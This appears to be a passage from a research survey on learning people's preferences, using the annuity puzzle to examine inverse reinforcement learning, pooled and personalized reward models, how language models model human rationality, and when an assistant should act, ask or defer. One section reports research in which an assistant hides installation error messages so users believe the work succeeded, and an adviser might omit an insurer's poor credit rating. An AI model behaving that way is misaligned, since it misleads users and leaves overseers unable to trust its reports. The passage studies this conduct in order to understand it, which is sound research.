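### What a learner trained on annuities would predict

The earlier learner, which can explain a refused annuity only with a bequest weight, gives both the giver and the regretter a weight of 2.25 and predicts that both will turn down a reverse mortgage. The giver does, but the regretter borrows all she can, which exposes a mistake that no change in the price of annuities would have revealed. If the learner's data include the doubter rejecting an annuity while in good health, it needs a weight of at least 2.4 to explain that choice. It therefore predicts that she will turn down the reverse mortgage, but she also borrows the full amount.

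The same learner would do better in the real market, where it would correctly predict that very few people borrow. If its formula treated bequests as a luxury, as Lockwood's does, it would also correctly predict that poorer owners borrow more often than richer ones.

But one owner's refusal is weak evidence about that owner's motives. In Nakajima and Telyukova's model, 99% of owners with a bequest motive refuse, as do 83% of those without one. A learner that started with even odds would therefore raise the chance of a bequest motive to only 54% after seeing an owner refuse. Low take-up across the population is stronger evidence against the idea that most owners are doubters or regretters with no other reason to refuse, since many of them would then borrow. Misunderstanding or a general distrust of financial companies could still explain the low take-up, because either could put people off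 both annuities and reverse mortgages.

The learner would make its worst mistakes where the loan involves something that annuities don't. It could not represent a retiree who hates owing money, and researchers have little evidence on how common such people are. It would also leave out the pleasure of staying in a familiar house and the money saved by neglecting repairs. Because its bequest term rewards only money left at death, it would advise a grandmother against borrowing to pay her grandson's university fees, although helping him may be why she was saving.

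## Reward models and language models

The learners discussed so far mostly learn from what people do with their own money. Reward models learn instead from comparisons in which every rater sees both options. This avoids one difficulty with market data, which is that people may never have been offered the option they didn't choose. But comparisons create another difficulty, because developers usually pool the answers of many different people.

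### One score for everyone

Suppose a developer asks many raters to choose between an annuity and keeping the cash. 60% of them want to leave money to someone, and they choose cash 90% of the time. The other 40% don't, and they choose cash 20% of the time. Overall, they choose cash in 62% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers scores cash 0.49 (ln(0.62/0.38)) above the annuity for everyone.

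Separate models would give cash an advantage of 2.20 in the larger group (60%) and a disadvantage of 1.39 in the smaller one (40%). The pooled score of 0.49 is too low for the larger group and has the wrong sign for the smaller one, so a chatbot trained on it would steer people in the smaller group away from the option they usually choose. The pooled score is also lower than the average of the two groups' scores weighted by size, which is 0.76.

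If each rater answers once and the data don't record who she is, more answers only make the 62% more precise. Very different populations would produce the same figure:

| Population | Cash wins | Same rater gives two different answers | Says "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups above | 62% | 24% | 0% |
| Everyone mildly prefers cash | 62% | 47% | 0% |
| 24% always want cash, and the rest don't mind and pick at random | 62% | 38% | 76% |

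In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that single anonymous answers reveal only the overall balance between two options. Asking the same rater twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting. In the paper's first population, two raters disagree 47% of the time but one rater contradicts herself only 24% of the time, so people must differ from one another. Letting raters say they have no preference reveals how many are picking at random. A developer needs both kinds of evidence to know whether to average the answers, personalize the model or ask for more information.

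The proof assumes that only a rater's lasting tastes link her two answers. But a real rater may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a mild preference look firm. We also can't infer the cause of a preference from its firmness, because the regretter, who dreads wasting her premium, would choose cash as steadily as the giver.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater is, what she knows and what errors she makes. If a model's input contains only the words "annuity" and "cash", all four explanations of the annuity puzzle are hidden context.

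Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The ranking of two options therefore depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose the developer adds a second annuity that costs the same but pays less. Raters choose cash over it 65% of the time and the better annuity over it 95% of the time. If raters see each pair equally often, cash wins 63.5% of its comparisons and the better annuity wins 66.5%. The reward model now ranks the better annuity above cash, although cash still wins 62% of direct comparisons between the two.

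The Borda count also gives too little weight to how much an option matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of them well off. The well-off applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the poorer ones. No method can always recover the average benefit across users from comparisons alone.

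Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, each range is a bell curve, and the probability that a rater prefers cash depends on the gap between the two curves' averages divided by the curves' combined spread. If cash wins 62% of the time, the gap is 0.31 times the spread. A gap of 0.31 with a spread of 1 fits that result as well as a gap of 3.1 with a spread of 10, so the model needs comparisons among many options to learn which ones divide people.

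Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot replies. Some raters had judged which reply was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. When the researchers trained the model on one kind of judgement, differences between the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they trained it on both kinds without labelling which was which, the figure fell to 53%. The method can therefore detect that something is missing, but it can't identify what, since either disagreement about bequests or disagreement about insurers would widen the annuity's range of scores.

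### Raters who can't see whether the insurer will pay

A rater who compares an annuity with cash has to guess whether the insurer will still be paying in thirty years. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happens and fill in the rest from their beliefs. A standard reward model trained on their choices learns how good an option looks to them, which may differ from how good it is.

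In the two-period fund, joining is worth 0.35 more than keeping the cash if the fund is sound and 1.15 less if it fails. A rater who puts the chance of failure at 36% values joining at about 0.19 less than keeping the cash (0.64 × 0.35 − 0.36 × 1.15). The reward model learns −0.19 from her, even if the fund cannot fail.

A chatbot trained on such scores can do well by making its work look good. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages, so the user assumes that everything worked. They prove that, under certain conditions, if this kind of training fails to produce the best behaviour, the resulting behaviour makes results look better than they are, wastes effort on making a good impression, or both. For an annuity adviser trained this way, leaving out an insurer's poor credit rating might earn as much approval as finding a sounder insurer.

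Lang and colleagues also ask what a learner could infer if it were given the rater's beliefs. Her comparisons would then sometimes determine the value of every outcome, up to an added constant, and sometimes leave enough ambiguity to lead to very bad decisions. Even given the 36%, a learner can infer only that her values for the two outcomes average −0.19, weighted by her beliefs. She may value them at 0.35 and −1.15, or both at −0.19 because she dislikes the fund whether or not it pays. A comparison between cash and a fund with a guarantee she believes in would distinguish these cases, because the fund would then have only one outcome for her to value.

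### A reward model for each person

A developer who knows which rater gave each answer can score responses separately for each person, but few people answer enough questions to train a whole reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to build everyone's reward from a few shared components and estimate only how much weight each person gives them. For retirement products, the components might be income for life, money for heirs and access to cash.

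Researchers often test these methods on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries compared replies from language models. A pooled reward model in *PEBS* (2026) predicted 64% of the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model with about a fourteenth as many parameters did only about three percentage points worse, which suggests that making the model larger would not help much. Some of the remaining errors may come from differences in taste, and others from people choosing inconsistently.

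*LoRe* (2025) uses shared components, and its predictions for new users improved steadily as it received more of their answers, while two rival methods barely improved. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a model specifically to adapt to new people, and one of its tests allows 50 comparisons from each person. A retiree makes only one real choice about an annuity, so a personalized learner would have to rely on hypothetical questions.

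The raters also have to provide the right kind of data. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needs different people to judge the same material, which PRISM's original design prevents. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies why raters must also differ in their tastes. If no rater cared about heirs, for example, a model that had to learn the components from the ratings would have no basis for including one for bequests, and couldn't adapt to a new user who did care.

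*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not use the raters' identities during training. The method represents each option as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected option from the preferred one, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. Each new user then answers a few questions, which are used to estimate how much weight she gives to each direction. On simulated driving and robot tasks, the method predicted new users' preferences better than an earlier method that relied on identities.

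This is compatible with the proof by Saravanan and colleagues, which concerns one pair of options at a time. Anonymous answers about many options can show what people tend to disagree about, and a new user's answers then show which side she takes. If a learner already knew the two groups in the annuity example, one choice of cash would raise the chance that a new user wants to leave a bequest from 60% to 87%, and a second would raise it to 97%.

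Sometimes one choice has to serve everyone, as when a pension plan sets a default. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues for maximizing the average reward across types of people, and shows how to calculate it from cases in which all types agree. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and one member of each answers the annuity question. Both choose cash 18% of the time and both choose the annuity 8% of the time. The logarithm of 18/8 is 0.81, which is the sum of the groups' scores (2.20 − 1.39), so their average is 0.41. The method is exact, but it discards the 74% of cases in which the two members disagree, and it requires knowing each rater's type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this information is often missing.

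Even a personal reward model describes which options someone favours, and only sometimes why:

| Why she picks cash | What could recover the reason | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to leave money | A personal model, if some of the options pay her heirs | Whether she is a giver or a regretter |
| Her pension already covers her needs | A model whose data include her pension | Without those data, she seems to dislike annuities |
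| She distrusts the insurer | A model that allows for her beliefs, if someone has measured them | Without that measurement, she seems to have a taste for guarantees |
| She makes a mistake | Repeated questions, if her mistakes are random | A consistent mistake looks like a preference |

The third row matters if the distrustful rater later learns that her insurer is safe. A personal model that had recorded her distrust as a preference for guarantees would keep paying extra for them on her behalf.

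### How rational language models think people are

A language model can take much more than a score as input. Given a retiree's account of her finances, it can suggest why she turned down an annuity, but the suggestion depends on the model's assumptions about how people choose.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take in 9,831 problems with recorded human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what people had done.

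Liu and colleagues also tested how the models infer preferences from choices. They showed the models 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked which choices suggested the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by human judges, who also tend to treat other people as rational. If a retiree refuses an annuity out of confusion, a chatbot and a human reader may both look for a sensible motive, such as providing for her children. The chatbot's explanation may then sound right to the reader because both have made the same mistake.

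What these models would predict about annuities is less clear, because the gambling test defined rationality as maximizing the average payoff. On average, annuities pay back less than they cost, so a model that applied this rule would predict that everyone refuses them, and low demand would not be a puzzle. A model that accounted for the value of insurance would predict that many people buy them.

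The models in that test date from 2024, and the evidence on newer models mostly concerns their own choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often when the description suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a routine purchase. Such descriptions also sway people, making them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers could check ten of the models for this pattern, and they found both changes in only 26% of model-description pairs. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the choices more like people's.

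Other studies find that models choose more rationally than people in some respects. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning moved models towards maximizing value, with little loss aversion. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but often answered questions about beliefs rationally. The most advanced models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. A model could also choose rationally and still predict that many people won't, so none of these results shows whether current models still overestimate how rationally people choose.

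Attempts to simulate particular people suggest that models need data about them. *InsurAgent* (2025) found a gap between language models' knowledge of flood insurance and their behavior when simulating buyers, and added survey data on how often different kinds of people buy it. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used several small models to simulate people's attitudes to retirement. The models missed the most common answers about how much investment risk people would take when given only demographic facts, but matched them when also given people's answers to other survey questions. The extra answers made little difference to simulated survival expectations, which fell with age as real people's do. On this evidence, models may be better at predicting how long a retiree expects to live than how cautious she is with money.

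### What chatbots advise

Around half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice on spending and investing, sent versions of these requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice every year from age 22.

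The simulated people saved a lot and spent their savings slowly. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings a year, in line with a popular rule of thumb. A standard economic model reproduced the advice on saving only with a discount factor of 1.034, which means valuing spending ten years from now about 40% more than spending today. Advice from the newer GPT-5.6 Terra implied almost the same discount factor, and advice from Gemini 3 Flash implied a higher one.

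Economists face the same question in explaining this advice as in explaining retirees' choices. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may allow for a bequest motive, although people rarely mentioned bequests in their requests. Or the chatbot may recommend too much saving to allow for people falling short of its recommendation. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times in different forms, which they can't do with a retiree. When the researchers replaced people's own requests with a detailed one that listed their finances and mentioned life-cycle planning, the discount factor fell to 0.99. Much of the apparent patience therefore came from how people had asked.

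The study doesn't show whether the chatbot would recommend an annuity, because the simulated savers could hold only bonds, shares and other risky assets. Spending no more than 4% a year protects a retiree against outliving her savings, but she gives up much of the spending an annuity would allow and may leave a large estate she never wanted.

Chatbots also seem to infer preferences that people haven't expressed. GPT-5.2 recommended holding more in shares when a request included the words "I am a man" than when the same request came from a woman. Quartz (2026) reports that seven chatbots gave inconsistent recommendations in a test that covered retirement withdrawals, and that some answers changed with the race or gender of the person described.

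### Reasons people give

A language model can use people's written explanations of their choices, which classical IRL cannot. Suppose a retiree writes that she is keeping her cash because an insurer once refused to pay her sister's claim. Her choices alone could not distinguish distrust of the terms from fear that an insurer will go bankrupt, but her explanation may. The model can recognize that she distrusts the terms and show her how reliably different insurers pay.

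But the model may interpret her reason correctly and still be unable to determine whether it is the real one. In the token game run by Luttmer and colleagues, players who refused because they overlooked how much less they would need to save couldn't have given that reason without noticing their mistake. Any player who explained a refusal by citing heirs or an unreliable insurer would have been wrong, because the game had neither. Retirees can have both, so an adviser can't rule out such an answer.

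People may also prefer to give reasons that sound respectable. Suppose 90% of givers say they are keeping the cash for their children, and so do 60% of regretters, who find that easier than admitting they dread wasting the premium. If the two types are equally common, hearing this reason raises the chance that a retiree is a giver only from 50% to 60%. A model that treated her stated reason as true would be far too confident that she is a giver.

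When people don't mention a concern, that is also weak evidence that they don't have it. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, people described their finances in an average of 43 words and used about 27 for each request. Only 6% mentioned needing ready access to their money, though the chatbot raised the subject in 84% of its replies. A retiree who doesn't mention her children in such a short message may still care a great deal about leaving them money.

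A retiree's stated reason is more credible if it fits the other things she does. If she says she is keeping her cash for her daughter, but then asks how to borrow as much as possible against her house, she is behaving more like the regretter than the giver. The model should then doubt the reason she gave, unless she plans to give her daughter the money now.

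## How a learner should decide which explanation holds

Choices, stated beliefs and reasons each fail to distinguish between some of the explanations. A learner can make more progress by combining them. It keeps all four explanations in its model, works out where they predict different behaviour, and looks for evidence there.

### Checking predictions against new choices

The learner should fit its model to some choices and test it on others. Lockwood did this by fitting a model to savings and care insurance, then using it to predict annuity ownership. The test choices must be ones for which the explanations make different predictions. The giver, the regretter, the doubter and the self-insurer all refuse the annuity that pays 1.8, so testing on a random tenth of such refusals would not show which explanation holds.

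Suppose the learner gives each of the four a 25% chance, and people do what their type predicts 80% of the time. It then sees a retiree's response to an annuity that pays 2.1, which the doubter and the self-insurer should buy and the others should refuse. If she buys, the chance that she is a doubter rises to 40%, and so does the chance that she is a self-insurer, while the other two fall to 10% each. More offers at other prices would push the two leading explanations towards 50% each but never separate them. (A real retiree may have several motives at once, so in practice the learner should estimate how strong each one is and not pick a single winner.)

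Sometimes the explanations disagree only about a product that nobody has offered yet. Economists can use structural models to predict how people would respond to it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had changed too little for past records to show what a large cut would do, so the economists estimated what drivers wanted under the high tax and then simulated their choices under lower ones. A learner could do the same for an annuity with new features. But if two explanations fit the old choices equally well, the learner will have two predictions, and somebody will have to offer the product to find out which is right.

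### Changes that matter to only one explanation

The most useful offer is one that should change the mind of one retiree and leave her twin where she was.

| Change | Who should now buy the annuity | Who should still refuse | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description in terms of monthly spending | Regretter | Giver | The giver may buy because the description leaves out her heirs |
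| Free life cover for her heirs | Giver | Regretter | A giver who distrusts insurers won't count on the cover, and the cover may ease the regretter's dread |
| A state guarantee of the income | Doubter | Self-insurer | It doesn't help with disputed claims, and the self-insurer may take it as official advice to buy |
| A right to cash out for care bills | Self-insurer | Doubter | The doubter may see it as a way to escape before the insurer fails |

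The description test is the weakest of these. Hershfield and colleagues suggest showing retirees the monthly income an annuity would provide, the share of their present spending it would cover, and the gap that would remain after Social Security. None of these figures shows what would be left to heirs, so a retiree who wants to leave money to her heirs could accept the annuity because she overlooked the effect on them. A fairer version would add what her heirs would receive if she died at 70, 80 or 90.

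The life cover has to be separate from the annuity, because a refund of the unused premium could persuade both the giver, whose heirs would get the money, and the regretter, who would no longer feel that the premium was wasted. With separate cover, a small first purchase of the annuity becomes worthwhile for the giver once the cover would pay her heirs more than about 60, while the regretter's imagined loss on the annuity doesn't change. If the retiree has to pay for the cover herself, the learner should watch whether she buys the cover, not the annuity. At a fair price, the giver would spend 12.8 of her 33.3 on the cover and still refuse the annuity, and the regretter would buy neither.

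The other two changes can be modest. The doubter starts to buy if the state promises to pay more than 11% of the income after a failure and she believes it. The self-insurer starts to buy if she could get back more than 20% of her premium when she faces a care bill. Hershfield and colleagues report that some annuities already let owners exchange future payments for a discounted lump sum, and they propose a limited exit window in which the insurer would first check the owner's health. A sick owner would probably get a poor price because she can expect fewer future payments, but that could still be enough to make the self-insurer buy.

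### What a test is worth

Suppose the learner has narrowed the explanations down to the giver and the regretter, and is considering whether to put 20% of the retiree's 33.3 into the annuity that pays 1.8. (Hershfield and colleagues describe a proposal to do this by default at age 67 with 20% of workplace savings above a threshold.)

If she is the regretter, she will have 16% more to spend if she lives, which is worth 0.5 × ln 1.16, or 0.074. Her estate shrinks, but she doesn't value it. If she is the giver, she gets the same 0.074, but a 20% smaller estate costs her 0.5 × 2.25 × ln(1/0.8), or 0.251, so she loses 0.177 overall. With m as the chance that her refusal is a mistake, the purchase helps on average only if

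0.074m > 0.177(1 − m)

which requires m to be above about 70%. A smaller purchase would hardly lower the bar, which is still 64% for the first unit.

If the learner starts at 50%, it should therefore leave the money alone. But it could first show her a new description of the annuity and ask what she would choose. Suppose 70% of mistaken refusers and 20% of givers would then buy.

| Her answer | How often | Chance that refusing was a mistake | Best action | Average gain |
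|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | 45% | 78% | Annuitize 20% | 0.018 |
| Still refuses | 55% | 27% | Leave the money alone | 0 |

The test is worth 0.45 × 0.018, or about 0.008 units of utility. For a retiree with total wealth of $100,000, that equals about $550 of spending in the first period. A perfect test would be worth 0.037 units, more than four times as much.

These probabilities are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If 40% of givers bought under the new description, a purchase would raise the chance of a mistake only to 64%. Neither answer would then change what the learner does, so the test would be useless. Even with the original figures, the test is useful only if the learner's initial estimate of the chance of a mistake is between 40% and 86%. With a lower estimate, the learner would leave the money alone whatever the answer, and with a higher one it would annuitize.

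Researchers would also find it hard to measure how many mistaken refusers a new description would win over, since they would first have to know who is mistaken. In the token game, where every refusal was a mistake, showing players only the final outcomes cut refusals from 25% to 13%, so it won over about 48% of those who would otherwise have refused. If the new description won over 48% of mistaken retirees instead of 70%, and 20% of givers still bought, the test would be worth almost nothing. The game had no givers, so it provides no evidence about the 20%.

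The calculation also assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing whether the retiree is a giver or a regretter. It gives both types the same weight on spending and gives the giver an additional weight on her estate. If we instead required each type's weights on spending and the estate to add up to the same total, the giver's loss would be 0.101 and the threshold would fall from 70% to 58%. We can't determine from her choices which scale is right.

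### Adding reasons and beliefs

The learner should also ask the retiree why she refused, and combine her answer with what she does. In the earlier example, 90% of givers and 60% of regretters said they were keeping the cash for their children. On its own, that answer moves the learner too little to change its decision. But suppose she agreed to buy under the new description, which raised the chance of a mistake to 78%, and she also says the cash was for her children. The chance falls back to 70%, fractionally short of what the purchase requires. If she doesn't mention her children, it rises to 93%. (Both figures assume that, within each type, people who give this reason respond to the description in the same way as people who don't.)

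The learner can do a similar check using the retiree's stated beliefs. With logarithmic utility and no other reason to hold cash, she should refuse the annuity that pays 1.8 only if she thinks the insurer has more than a 44% chance of failing. If she says 10%, distrust of the insurer's finances can't be her whole reason, and the learner should ask about care bills, disputed claims and heirs. Even the 29% average in the survey by Briggs and colleagues would be too low to justify refusing in this example.

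Language models could ask these questions in ordinary conversation, but they may not ask the most useful ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a model that asks people about films starts with broad topics such as genre and decade, then moves to directors, visual style and finally details such as special effects. That order suits films, but for annuities a broad question about attitudes to risk could fail to rule out any of the four explanations, while a narrow one about a state guarantee could show which explanation holds. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how language models' own preferences about what to find out shape a series of questions. Two chatbots with different preferences of this kind could therefore question the same retiree and reach different conclusions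 about her.

### How learners choose what to test

Most IRL methods take the observed behaviour as given. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose the environments in which it watches someone. No experiment can detect a constant added to every reward or a change in the units of reward, but neither affects what the person does.

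If the learner can set up any environment it likes, it can remove the rest of the ambiguity quickly:

1. Pair up the states and let the person choose between the two in each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is her favourite.
2. Find her least favourite in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite.
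4. Change the odds of each gamble according to her answer, halving the range of possible values each time.

In the earlier model with 900 states, this would take about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to place all the others to within 1% of the distance between worst and best. But each experiment has to reveal what she would do in every state, and the learner must be able to move her between states at will. The second requirement can't be met for a retiree's health, because no one can offer her a coin toss between perfect health and a nursing home.

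Amin and Singh therefore also studied a learner with a limited set of environments. The learner picks the environment that would rule out the most candidate rewards if the person responded in the least informative way. They tested this method on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where the learner could add walls and the largest reward was 10. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the inferred rewards was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was more than 5.

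The same rule gives an order for the annuity tests. Suppose the four types are equally likely and always act in character. Offering an annuity that pays 2.1 rules out two types whether or not the retiree buys. Offering a state guarantee rules out three if she buys but only one if she refuses. So the learner should change the price first. If she buys, it should withdraw the better price and offer the guarantee. If she refuses, it should offer life cover for her heirs. Two offers would then identify her type. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) extends the idea to different kinds of evidence. The learner knows in advance how it will interpret each kind and picks the one that guarantees the largest gain in information. For example, it could use this method to choose between asking about beliefs and making another offer.

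A learner doesn't always need to know the whole reward. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment where the learner's best plan, given what it knows, is likely to fall furthest short of the best possible plan. In one maze, a person walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. Watching her repeatedly in the same maze reveals only that goal. By moving the obstacles, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

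Choosing environments carefully helped in some harder simulated tasks but not in others. In new versions of a continuous maze, rewards learned from carefully chosen environments led to 71% of expert performance, compared with 53% for random ones. On two of the three simulated robots, random choice did slightly better. Much of the improvement came from watching people in more than one environment.

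*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) separates learning a person's reward from acting well for that person. An economist studying bequest motives wants to know how much the giver values her estate, but an adviser can stop asking once he knows that she should keep her cash. Bajgar and colleagues designed a rule for each goal and proved a limit on how many demonstrations their method for acting well needs on average before its policy is probably close to the best.

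They also found a flaw in an earlier method, which selects the situations where the person's action is most uncertain. Their test environment includes a jail that no one can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the person acts at random, and the method never stops selecting the jail. A learner could likewise keep trying to determine exactly how much the healthy woman in the earlier model of health costs would annuitize, since very different amounts would suit her almost equally well.

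All these methods assume that people choose well, though the more recent ones allow for random noise. Changing the environment can still expose a consistent mistake if it leads to contradictory choices. No bequest weight fits a regretter who refuses both an annuity that pays 2.1 and fair life cover, because refusing the annuity implies a weight of at least 1.1 and refusing the cover implies a weight of at most 1. But a learner whose model doesn't allow for mistakes couldn't explain the contradiction. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains even when a person can deliberately show a machine what she wants, if the two of them work on only one task.

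*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates, some of whom misperceive the results. For example, someone who overlooks half of an option's successes will treat one that works 80% of the time exactly as someone who sees the results accurately treats one that works 40% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell these two people apart, however long it watches.

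Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail on purpose. This reveals confirmation bias, in which people explain away failures of an option they already believe in, so they keep choosing it when an unbiased person would soon give it up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart reliably. But deliberate failures don't identify the person who overlooks successes, because she still notices failures. A test has to target the mistake the learner suspects, which is also why the annuity table needs a different change for each explanation.

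### Whether to act, ask or defer

If several explanations remain, the learner may still know enough to act. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule. If one action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, the learner should take it. If each possible preference has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the learner should ask the question that would decide between those preferences. If no action meets the person's requirements, the learner should propose the smallest change to the requirements that would let some action meet them.

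All three cases arise with annuities. A learner that can't tell whether a retiree is a giver or a self-insurer doesn't need to ask which she is, because at a payout of 1.8 both should keep their cash. If she could be either a giver or a regretter, no choice suits both, so the learner should ask. If she wants income for life, free access to all her savings and an undiminished estate, the learner should tell her that no product offers all three and ask which she would give up.

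Li and colleagues tested language models on problems such as choosing a flat or scheduling a meeting. GPT-6 Astra picked the right kind of response in 93% of 4,320 tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors came in cases where it already had enough information to act. Claude 5 Sonnet's errors followed a similar pattern. In a separate set of paired tasks, GPT-6 Astra got 77% of pairs right, which rose to 98% when the instructions spelled out what a complete answer had to contain, so part of the problem lay in the instructions. Each task had only one source of uncertainty, though, while a retiree's refusal to buy an annuity usually involves several.

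Li and colleagues' rule also assumes that the person can answer the deciding question, but the regretter may not know that she is one. When asking doesn't help, the learner can leave the decision to her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this choice as an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at first. The robot can decide for her, let her decide, or do nothing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot will always let a fully rational person decide. If she makes mistakes, it will let her decide only if it is uncertain about what she wants. A learner that was certain it had found a regretter would therefore have no reason to consult her.

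In the example with the new description, deferring to the retiree works as well as deciding for her. If the learner shows her the description and lets her choose, she buys if she is persuaded and refuses otherwise. The average gain is 0.008, the same as when the learner treats her answer as evidence and makes the decision itself. The two approaches differ only if the learner starts out below 40%, when it would keep her money in cash even if she were persuaded, or above 86%, when it would overrule a second refusal.

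If even that doesn't settle which explanation holds, there is a good reason to keep the cash for now. Hershfield and colleagues note that waiting lets people take account of news about their health and interest rates before they make a commitment they mostly can't undo. The retiree gives up the mortality credit while she waits, but she can still buy an annuity next year.

### Objections to testing people

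A test can create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Anchors and descriptions change what people will accept for an annuity, so a retiree who buys after reading about monthly spending may have acquired a new wish instead of correcting an error. This is a serious problem for the description test, but less so for tests of life cover, guarantees and cash-out rights, which change the offer and not just its description. To check the effect of a description, the learner can return a week later with a version that covers income, access to cash and heirs, and see whether her choice lasts. If it keeps changing although she understands the contract, she is undecided rather than mistaken, and the learner should leave the choice to her.

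A researcher could also find the doubters quickly by announcing a state guarantee that doesn't exist, but some of them would then buy an annuity because of a lie. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that tests need consent and low stakes. A learner can instead ask what the retiree would do if the state guaranteed the income, as long as it makes clear that the question is hypothetical. Her answer will be weaker evidence than a real purchase, but the question can't mislead her into buying an annuity.

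Testing also burdens the person. Biechy and colleagues concede that even 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in real life, and recommend stopping as soon as the information is no longer worth the trouble. The earlier calculation gives a rough limit, since a test worth $550 justifies a ten-minute conversation but not several meetings with a paid adviser.

The hardest practical problem is that most people decide about an annuity only once, so a learner can't run a series of trials on one retiree. It can, however, compare many retirees. Suppose a pension plan offers a guarantee to a random half of its members, and 20% of them buy an annuity, compared with 12% of the rest. If the guarantee deters nobody, about 8% of members buy because of it. That figure gives the learner a better starting probability than an arbitrary 25%, though it doesn't identify the doubters among those who still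 refuse. If insurers offered a trial period, the same retiree could choose twice.

The last objection is paternalism. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying how rational people are assumed to be from one comparison to the next, and finds that this improves reward learning even when the method detects biases imperfectly. But it warns of paternalism if a language model decides what is true despite what people have explicitly said. An adviser would be doing that if it overruled a person's refusal because it had diagnosed a mistake.

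The example suggests that overruling would rarely be worth it. The learner would need to start out more than 86% sure that the retiree was making a mistake before it had any reason to ignore a second refusal. If it started out 90% sure, ignoring second refusals would add only 0.006 units of utility on average, equivalent to about $400 for a retiree with $100,000. A modest dislike of being overruled would cancel that gain.

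A default with an easy exit is a milder step. If three quarters of givers opted out and every regretter stayed in, a 20% default would help on average once 37% of refusals were mistakes, compared with 70% if no one opted out. But regretters dread losing their premiums, so they may opt out too. If half of them did, the threshold would be 54%.
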